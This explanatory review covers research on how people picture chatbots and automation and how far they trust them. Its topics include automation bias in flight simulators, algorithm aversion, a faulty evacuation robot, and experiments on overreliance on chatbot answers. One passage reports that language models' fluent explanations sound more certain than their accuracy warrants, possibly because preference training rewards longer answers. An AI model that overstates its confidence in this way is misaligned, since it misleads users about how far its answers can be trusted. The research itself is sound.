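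Friedman and Millett also asked students whether computers make decisions. Nearly all (95%) described computers as systems that follow rules or lack free will, but they drew opposite conclusions. One thought that a computer does decide, using "a clear strict algorithm", while another thought that somebody else had already made the decisions and programmed them in. People who believe that machines only follow rules can therefore still disagree about whether machines are agents.

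Students found intentions harder to explain. Although 45% thought computers had intentions, none of those students could give more than a vague reason. The 45% is higher than the share Verasight found for AI assistants in 2025. The two groups are too different to compare properly, but some people clearly held this belief long before chatbots.

The two cases could not test whether the students believed computers were infallible, because Friedman and Millett told them that the computer had made an error. In ordinary life, people first have to work out whether they or the machine made the error.

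Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Google Now. Users often began with everyday speech, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then simplified the request until it worked. All of them had learned to use fewer words. Common tactics included using only keywords, speaking slowly and changing accent. One user, Viv, explained that the assistant was searching for keywords and "doesn't care what you say around it".

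Viv's explanation is close to the literal-obedience belief because it assumes the machine will carry out a command once the user finds the right words. It was also a sensible way to think about assistants that were reliable mainly for simple tasks such as setting reminders.

Users who considered themselves non-technical were more likely to blame themselves when a request failed, while those with more technical knowledge were more likely to blame the technology. Richard, a project manager, said he had not been using the right words. Rob, a data analyst, forgave the failures because he knew that speech recognition was hard and expected it to fail.

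Some of the self-blame was probably undeserved. Four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, a problem the men reported less consistently. Denise wondered whether she had been speaking clearly enough, but the assistant may have been bad at recognising her voice.

Users' self-blame did not protect the assistant's reputation for long. Luger and Sellen found that most users made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed at an important task two to six times. They then used the assistant only for simple jobs or, like Sarah, more or less gave up on it.

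### Magic, search and prediction

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users about privacy and asked them how ChatGPT handles what they type. Some drew diagrams. The researchers found three pictures of how an answer arises:

| Picture | People | What happens to a question |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | It goes in, and an answer somehow comes out |
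| Super searcher | 8 | The system picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds |
| Stochastic parrot | 6 | A trained model generates the answer one word at a time |

The researchers did not assign the remaining person to any of the three.

The "super searcher" is much like the database answer that 45% chose in the Searchlight survey, but here people came up with it without a list of options. Some added details that resemble the survey's other wrong answers. One imagined rules that matched keywords to databases, and another assumed that humans helped produce the responses, so the pollsters evidently did not invent these ideas.

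All six people who saw ChatGPT as a "stochastic parrot" had technical backgrounds. Heavy use alone was not enough to produce this view, since one of the four people who saw ChatGPT as magic could not imagine getting through a day's work without it. Another of the four said she had never thought about how it worked before. She may have formed her view only because an interviewer asked for one, which is a risk in all such studies.

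How people pictured the machine affected which risks they could imagine. If a company trains a model on its users' conversations, a personal detail from one person's chat could appear in someone else's. Some participants thought the company used their messages only to judge whether the model's answers were good. One of them could not see how the zip code she had typed could affect a future answer.

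The idea that a chatbot works by searching can be nearly right about one chatbot and badly wrong about another. In March 2023, Capra and Arguello watched 10 students use a page with a web search on one side and a chatbot on the other (*How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, 2023). The chatbot did not use the search results, but several students assumed that it was summarising them. The design probably encouraged this, because everything students typed into the search box also went to the chatbot automatically.

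*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 students using Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, also most often pictured it as a search engine. They were nearly right, because Copilot does run a web search and base its answers on the results. It also displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it works. A person who had held this view since 2023 would have become more accurate only because chatbots had changed.

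But the students then wrongly assumed that a linked page supported the answer beside it. One of them asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and pointed to a link whose address ended in .org.uk as a sign of reliability. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe training in how to talk to people in distress, which used "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but now had some doubts. Most students never checked the linked page, because seeing a citation satisfied them.

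*Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research group CNTI, found similar habits among weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", and many interviewees took a list of sources as proof of accuracy. One American felt no need to check because checking was always possible. Many also assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to.

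These users held a modest version of the infallibility belief. They trusted the sources and thought the chatbot passed them on unchanged. This idea is easy to form because people borrow from what they already know. In the focus groups reported in *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), people built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them to familiar objects.

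### Blaming the prompt

The belief that computers do exactly what they are told survives in the idea that a chatbot would have given a good answer if the user had asked properly. The students in Seymour and colleagues' study often blamed themselves when Copilot did not find what they wanted, thinking they should have written a better prompt.

The users disagreed about what made a prompt better. Some included as much detail as possible because they thought this would produce a detailed answer. Others split the task into several short prompts because they thought the chatbot missed things in long ones. Still others wrote as they would to a person. They had learned these methods mostly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. None mentioned using advice from chatbot companies.

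Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that people understand these systems through ideas carried over from predictable machines and from working with other people, and that both are misleading. The students used both, with some looking for the exact command and others briefing the system as they would a colleague.

Many of the students also believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as the sources had not changed. That is true of a conventional program but not of a language model.

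The theory that bad answers come from bad prompts is hard to disprove from experience, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question right half the time, whatever the wording. A user who rewords the question after a wrong answer has a 50% chance of getting a right one next, and will naturally credit the new wording, though repeating the original question would have worked just as often. If the second answer is also wrong, the user can conclude that the wording still needs work. People who learn this way could easily end up with contradictory methods that all seem to have worked.

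The wording of a request sometimes affects a chatbot's answer. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to book a hotel through a chatbot. People in trial sessions had received inconsistent responses, partly because they worded their requests differently, so the researchers gave the participants pretested prompts. But one student in Capra and Arguello's study complained of getting much the same answer however the question was phrased.

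None of this shows how often rewording helps. A proper test would ask a chatbot the same question many times in the same words and many times in different words, to see whether rewording made more difference than asking again. Rewording also has limits, since a more careful question about the minor poet may just produce a different wrong year.

A trainee physics teacher in Germany lowered their rating of ChatGPT's answers from 4 out of 5 to 2, explaining that "the more complex the question, the worse the answer." The trainee was one of 39 asked to judge ChatGPT's lesson plans for clarity, correctness, precision and suitability for the class in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024). This theory is useful because it places the fault in the machine and gives some idea of when to be careful.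 But the trainee could recognise a bad lesson plan, and most people asking about an unfamiliar subject cannot recognise a bad answer.

It is unclear how many people blame the prompt when a chatbot makes a mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how they would react to particular chatbot mistakes. For factual errors, about 12% of the responses blamed a human error such as unclear input, and 18% called the error minor. These mistakes were hypothetical, and people might have reacted differently if they had written the question themselves.

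People also blame other users. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged situations in which an AI had behaved badly towards someone. The more knowledgeable participants often blamed that person's poor prompting, and one said that the person "did not give clear parameters". With voice assistants, non-technical users had been the ones who tended to excuse the machine. Perhaps learning about prompts gives knowledgeable people a new reason to excuse it, although these participants were judging a stranger's prompts, which is easier than admitting that their own were bad.

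A person who blames the prompt for a wrong answer has no reason to trust the chatbot less. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees had received wrong information at least once, but they corrected the chatbot or asked again, and kept using it. They were much less forgiving of the news media. Rewording a question can fix only the errors that people notice, and in the cases the researchers watched, people noticed that an answer was out of date because they already knew the subject well. One person, for example, had been given last year's football schedule.

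### "AI is like ..."

The interviews are also hard to combine because they cover different things. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of how people understand AI systems and found that some test whether people understand a particular system, while others look for popular theories about a whole class of systems. A student's account of Copilot belongs to the first kind, and a person's idea of "AI" to the second.

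The largest collection of ideas about AI in general comes from Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. They missed four months because of technical problems, which left 12 months of data and 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged these groups by hand into 20 types of metaphor. The most common were a tool and a brain, with 10% each. These are some of the others:

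| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A child | 4% | Rose |
| A synthesizer, which combines things into something new | 3% | Fell |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |

Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to compare pronouns. For "AI is a teacher", the model estimated whether "he" or "she" was a more probable replacement for "AI" than "it". "He is a teacher" is much more natural than "It is a teacher", so this metaphor counted as human-like. "AI is a calculator" would not count as human-like. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period.

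The researchers scored each metaphor's warmth by comparing its meaning with lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness, and scored competence the same way. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

These scores are weaker evidence of how people think AI works than they seem. One person compared AI to a librarian who can recite information about every book on the shelves. If more people said "librarian" and fewer said "library", the human-likeness score would rise, though both describe a machine that looks up what it has stored. People also weren't moving towards a more accurate picture. The synthesizer metaphor, which is probably the closest of these to how a language model composes text, became less common.

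The warmth figure is less reliable. The scale runs from -1 to 1, so if the average score started close to zero, a tiny change would be a large percentage. A rise from 0.05 to 0.07, for example, is a 40% increase. Some scores are also odd, such as "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" counting as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Mistakes like these may average out over thousands of answers, but they make it hard to know what a rise of 41% means.

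People who describe AI as human-like may also see it as infallible. One person said AI was like a professor "because it always has the answer", and another compared it to a god because it knows everything. So the decline of the computer and search engine metaphors does not show that fewer people thought AI was always right.

None of the 20 types was about machines turning on people, although a few answers came close by mentioning the Terminator or comparing AI to a tame wolf that could be dangerous. People were answering a question about how AI works, so they had little reason to bring up their fears.

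Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the metaphors predicted how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date accounted for 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent tended to trust it more, and human-likeness had a smaller effect in the same direction. Those who compared AI to a thief trusted it less.

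Most of the variation in trust was therefore unrelated to the metaphors, as far as the researchers could measure. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already trust AI may choose more favorable metaphors. In the video experiments, presenting language models as companions made them seem more human-like but did not make people trust them more. Women's metaphors were more human-like than men's, yet women trusted AI less. Warmth rose while competence fell, so the trends do not show whether trust went up or down.

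The series ends in August 2024, so it can't be used to tell whether people continued to describe AI in more human terms after that. Ratings for intentions and free will stayed steady in the later video experiments, which is slight evidence that they did not, but someone can call a chatbot a friend or a teacher without believing that it has intentions or free will.

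## Experiments on trust in machines before chatbots

To study how people respond to machine errors they might not notice, researchers need to know the right answer and plant the errors themselves. Psychologists were doing this long before chatbots, using flight simulators, photographs of camouflaged soldiers, reordered search results and a robot in a smoky hallway.

Much of this work is about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can make people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or make a mistake by following the aid's instructions.

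### Wrong instructions in a flight simulator

The best-known demonstration is a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

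Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions on another six:

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The students could have checked the instructions just by glancing at another part of the screen.

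After the flights, these students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it had reported about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They may have trusted it more at the start. People can therefore rely too much on a machine without believing that it is always right. A pollster who asked these students about the aid after the flights would have recorded a fair amount of doubt.

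The last row of the table also shows that students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, so the aid did more good than harm. Following it was a reasonable policy if all errors were equally serious, but in a real cockpit some errors are more serious than others.

Students' beliefs about the aid's role seem to have mattered, since those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said that people like to take shortcuts. The article also describes people making less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and deferring to the computer as an authority smarter than they are. Of these explanations, only deference involves anything like a belief that computers are infallible.

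Experienced people made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots in another simulation shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. These findings are a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say they check AI answers or can spot the false ones. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

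Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help watch the screen did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed as many unreported events as everyone else.

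People miss a machine's errors partly because they aren't paying attention to it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people who missed errors had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. People mostly neglected the machine when they also had a manual task, like the joystick task Skitka's students had. If the machine is usually right, that may be a sensible use of limited attention.

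Automation bias has also appeared in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks. The report says the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Expecting a machine to be perfect

In other experiments, people turned down help from a machine that performed better than they did. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes several of these. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and had to decide whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer program that supposedly scanned the photographs for contrasts also gave an answer.

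In one experiment, students saw the program's answer for each picture before making their own decision. They had an estimated 27% chance of getting a picture wrong when the program was wrong, and 13% when it was right. These figures did not depend on whether the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

In other experiments, students made their own decision before seeing the program's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own.

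Dzindolet and colleagues thought the timing of the advice explained the difference in results, because people who see a verdict first can rely on it instead of looking carefully. They expected a human adviser's verdict to have the same effect, which would mean that automation bias is not specific to machines. However, the experiments also measured different things, since one recorded answers to individual pictures and the others recorded a single choice about payment.

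Some people rejected the program for reasons other than distrust. In one experiment, 23% of students said they chose as they did because they trusted the program less than themselves, while others thought their reward should depend on their own work. More students gave the second kind of reason when the alternative was another person's decisions (44%) than when it was the program's (17%), so some of the preference for one's own judgement is unrelated to computers.

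Students had high expectations of the program before they saw it work. The researchers told them that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 pictures. On average, the students predicted about 14 errors (93% accuracy) if the aid was a program and 46 (77%) if it was another student.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated automated aids above human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aid's help. To explain this, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", meaning that they expect machines to be nearly perfect and so notice a machine's errors more, and judge them more harshly, than a person's.

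This harshness can be reasonable if the machine follows fixed rules. A tired student who misses an obvious soldier may well spot the next one, but a conventional program will miss the same soldier every time, which suggests that its rules are faulty. People who believe that computers follow instructions literally therefore have a reason to treat one error as a sign of many. This reasoning fails when the machine's strengths differ from a person's. A program that looks for contrasts might miss an obvious soldier but still find several that people can't see.

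Without feedback, a student would notice only the program's failures. *Learning From the Slips of Others* reports that machine errors stand out more on tasks people find easy, and that a machine's first failure has a strong and lasting effect on how people interact with the machine.

In three further studies with the camouflage task, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that students considered the program trustworthy at first, but distrusted even reliable programs after seeing them make errors. Students who were told why the program might err trusted and relied on it more.

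The explanation increased trust even when the program did not deserve more. Knowing why a machine fails is useful only if it helps people predict when it will fail. A student who knows that the program can mistake a shadow for a soldier should check the shadowy pictures, but may instead just feel reassured that the errors have an understandable cause.

### Two beliefs in one schema

The perfect automation schema combines beliefs about how well machines work and what an error means. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), by Huber, Lee, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, introduced a questionnaire that measures the two separately. Merritt and colleagues later explained that statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" measure high expectations, while statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then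 it is broken" measure all-or-none thinking.

In two studies, people completed a questionnaire measuring their expectations of automation and their all-or-none thinking about it, then worked with imperfect automated aids. Scores on the two measures were only weakly related. People with more all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, while people with high expectations did not.

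The high-expectations statements are close to the infallibility belief, so this result makes the original explanation less convincing. People apparently turn against a machine when they expect it to be excellent and also think a single mistake makes it useless, not because of high expectations alone. Many search engine users in Pew's 2012 survey, for example, expected a great deal of search engines but were not put off by errors.

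Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, point out that the questionnaire had poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to statements about supposedly the same belief did not agree well. This can hide a real relationship, so poor measurement may partly explain the weak link between the two beliefs. Their updated version was more consistent but no better at predicting whether people would trust or use a machine.

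### Search results in the wrong order

People already used search engines every day, so researchers could test their trust in a familiar machine by secretly changing its output. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave American college students ten search tasks and recorded their eye movements. Some students saw Google's results in the original order, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw all ten in reverse.

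The students strongly favored links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant to the task. Students who saw poorer results looked at them more carefully, but not enough to make up for the bad ordering. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, also found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page.

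Pan and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's ability to rank results. Habit and convenience could explain some of the students' preference for high-ranked results, since a person who reads from the top and clicks the first result that looks good enough will favor those results even with no opinion of Google. But this habit was probably useful because Google was usually accurate.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). The students looked at a reversed page of results for an average of 37.6 seconds, and at a normal one for 16.5 seconds. A result's position still had more influence than its relevance on how much they looked at it, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. On the reversed pages, about half of the first clicks went to the bottom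 result, which Google had ranked first.

The replication is encouraging, but its title overstates the result. Most of the German students were taking courses related to library and information studies, so they may have learned how to judge search results. Several of the tasks were also easy to get right from the description alone, such as finding the homepage of Hamburg's zoo. The students rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task, whereas Pan and colleagues had used outside judges. Students may have rated a result higher because they had clicked on it, which would make relevance look more important than it was. Pew's surveys, with far larger samples, had found no drop between 2004 and 2012 in the share of searchers who considered search engines fair.

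### Following a faulty robot

One of these experiments took place at Georgia Tech, which described it in a 2016 news release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A researcher secretly controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room on the way and drove around in circles.

While the volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

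Paul Robinette and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants followed a robot in an evacuation scenario, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Nobody who left the room ignored the robot, but according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), another two people never left and the researchers excluded two more.

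The experiment does not show that people believed such robots were infallible, although Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought they seemed to believe the robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault." Half of the participants had just watched the robot make a mistake, so they can hardly have thought it never made any. Some participants said they had followed it because of the sign on its side, which suggests they thought it had been built for emergencies and might lead them to a better exit.

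The researchers also considered other explanations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, participants may have realised they were not in real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The headline goes beyond the evidence, since the robot guided everyone and nobody tested whether people would have followed a human guide less readily.

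Only an error during the emergency itself put some people off, and even then some followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. By contrast, in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech. Perhaps smoke and an alarm leave people little time to consider what they know about a robot. The participants may also have thought that a robot that got lost on the way to a conference room could still find the fire exits.

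### Machines as expert and rigid

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of trusting something because a machine produced it. It is broader than the other ideas in these experiments because it can apply to a news story or a credit score as well as to advice, and people can use it without any experience of the machine. It would explain why students expected an unfamiliar program to be better than another student at finding soldiers.

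For years, researchers had no standard way of measuring how strongly a person relies on this shortcut. *Machine heuristic (2024)* developed one in three studies. In the first, 270 people described machines in their own words. The researchers turned the answers into statements and tested them on two further groups of 448 and 411 people. The result was a seven-item scale and six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

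"Expert" is close to the belief that machines are infallible, and "rigid" is close to the belief that they do exactly what they are told. Both contribute to the same mental shortcut, which supports the idea that these beliefs are connected in people's minds. Rigidity can be a reason to trust a machine, because a machine that cannot bend the rules cannot do a favor for a friend. The scale does not show how common the shortcut is, or whether it has become more common, because there are no earlier results to compare with these.

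### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. In their five studies, participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's next forecasts would determine their earnings. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines (2026)* summarises the main explanation, that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans after seeing them make the same mistakes.

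In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result expected people to prefer human advice.

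The perfect automation schema can explain both findings. The people in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so they relied on their general expectation that machines are good at such tasks. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make wrong forecasts, and some probably concluded that it did not work. No model can forecast perfectly, because the outcomes depend partly on luck, but someone who expects a machine to be either right or broken will take even an unavoidable error as a sign that it is broken.

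The experiments differed in more than whether people saw the algorithm make an error. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. This fits the soldier experiments, in which most students relied on their own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People who reject a machine's advice may therefore be confident in their own judgement rather than distrustful of machines.

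The schema also implies that people who never check a machine may keep trusting it, because they never find its mistakes. In Skitka's experiment, a student who followed a wrong instruction without looking at the gauges could not know it was wrong. Students who reported more errors by the aid tended to make fewer themselves in the published correlations, though Skitka interprets the correlations the opposite way. It is unclear whether students checked the aid because they doubted it, or whether checking led them to doubt it.

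People who catch a machine's errors may come to trust it too little. The 2025 paper *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, as Skitka's students did, and suggests the perfect automation schema as a possible reason. But seeing an error does not always stop people from relying on a machine. Half of the people who followed the robot in the smoky hallway had already seen it fail.

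*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the schema to ChatGPT, arguing that many early users trusted its answers because people commonly assume machines are perfect until they see how they behave. That may be true of those users, but not of the wider public in March 2023, when most Americans had never used ChatGPT and already distrusted it. Some may have heard about its errors from other people or the news. The experiments do not show whether hearing about a machine's errors has the same effect as seeing them, because participants learned about the errors in the laboratory, usually by watching them happen.

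## Experiments on trust in chatbots

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help people much if they can't tell which answers are wrong. To test whether people can tell, researchers show them right and wrong answers from language models and record which ones they believe or act on. In many of these experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, much more often than the best chatbots are now. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they get them in everyday use.

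### Measuring unwarranted trust

To measure misplaced trust, researchers can ask people how likely each answer is to be right, then compare their average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

calibration gap = mean confidence − accuracy

To measure misplaced reliance, they can count how many of the wrong answers people accepted:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

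In an example with invented numbers, Maria asks a chatbot 100 questions, and it gets 70 right. Her average confidence in the answers is 85%, so her calibration gap is 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points. She accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 24 ÷ 30 = 80%.

Either number can be misleading on its own. Maria would have had a calibration gap of zero if she had been 70% confident in every answer, even without knowing which 30 were wrong. Rejecting every answer would have reduced her overreliance rate to zero, but she would also have rejected the 70 that were right.

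A remedy for overreliance can also make people reject right answers. Suppose Maria at first accepted 63 of 70 right answers and 24 of 30 wrong ones. After the company adds a warning, she accepts 49 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but she now rejects 14 more right answers as well as nine more wrong ones. That might be a good trade if she is asking about drug doses and a bad one if she is doing a crossword.

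The overreliance rate also includes mistakes that people would have made without the chatbot, so experiments need a comparison group that works alone. A high rate doesn't prove that people trust the chatbot, because people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

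When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The higher the probability of the option it picks, the more likely that option is to be right. Chatbots normally show users only the text of the answer, not these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much this limits users' ability to judge whether an answer is right.

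The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes. The researchers included many that the models answered with low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who judged GPT-3.5 also misjudged the accuracy of its answers by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident.

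The 29-point figure is a stricter measure than the simple calibration gap. It comes from grouping answers by confidence and measuring the error in each group, so overconfidence in some answers can't cancel out underconfidence in others. Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" differently, to mean how much worse people's calibration was than the model's.

In a further set of experiments, each participant saw some answers with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation from a person is often a sign that they know the subject, but it is a much weaker sign from a language model, which can also produce a hundred fluent words in support of a wrong answer.

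Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models' explanations sounded more certain than they should have. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow supports that answer.

Medical advice is a harder test, because most patients can't check it against their own knowledge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on an online health platform. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the answers. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing which. They judged 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy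 answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

The paper's title overstates what this evidence shows, because people who don't know that a machine wrote an answer can only be showing trust in the text, not in machines. The doctors' answers were also easy to improve on in style. One of them, about how an American football player should tape his fingers, was full of typing errors.

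The "low accuracy" label is doubtful too. It covered answers that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse, so a "low accuracy" answer was not necessarily wrong. When six other physicians later rated the answers without knowing who had written them, their accuracy ratings for GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly. Physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3 much lower. The original ratings seem to have come from physicians who knew the source, so some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than their label implied.

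The study is still good evidence that people accept medical advice because it reads well. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes similar behavior in research on information searches. People who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

### Acting on wrong answers

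Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people did when a chatbot gave them wrong answers and compared them with people who had no chatbot. They used reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

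In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot beside the question. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence. People opened the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

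| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

The researchers call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73% of the time.

The 80% and 73% figures exaggerate the harm, because people without a chatbot also got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot suggested the mistake people were likely to make anyway. The drop in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, its wrong answers turned about one in four of their answers from right to wrong. That is still a lot for questions that many people could have solved with a minute's thought.

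The chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for those working alone. The calibration gap, or the difference between confidence and accuracy, was therefore about 26 points with the chatbot and 19 without it.

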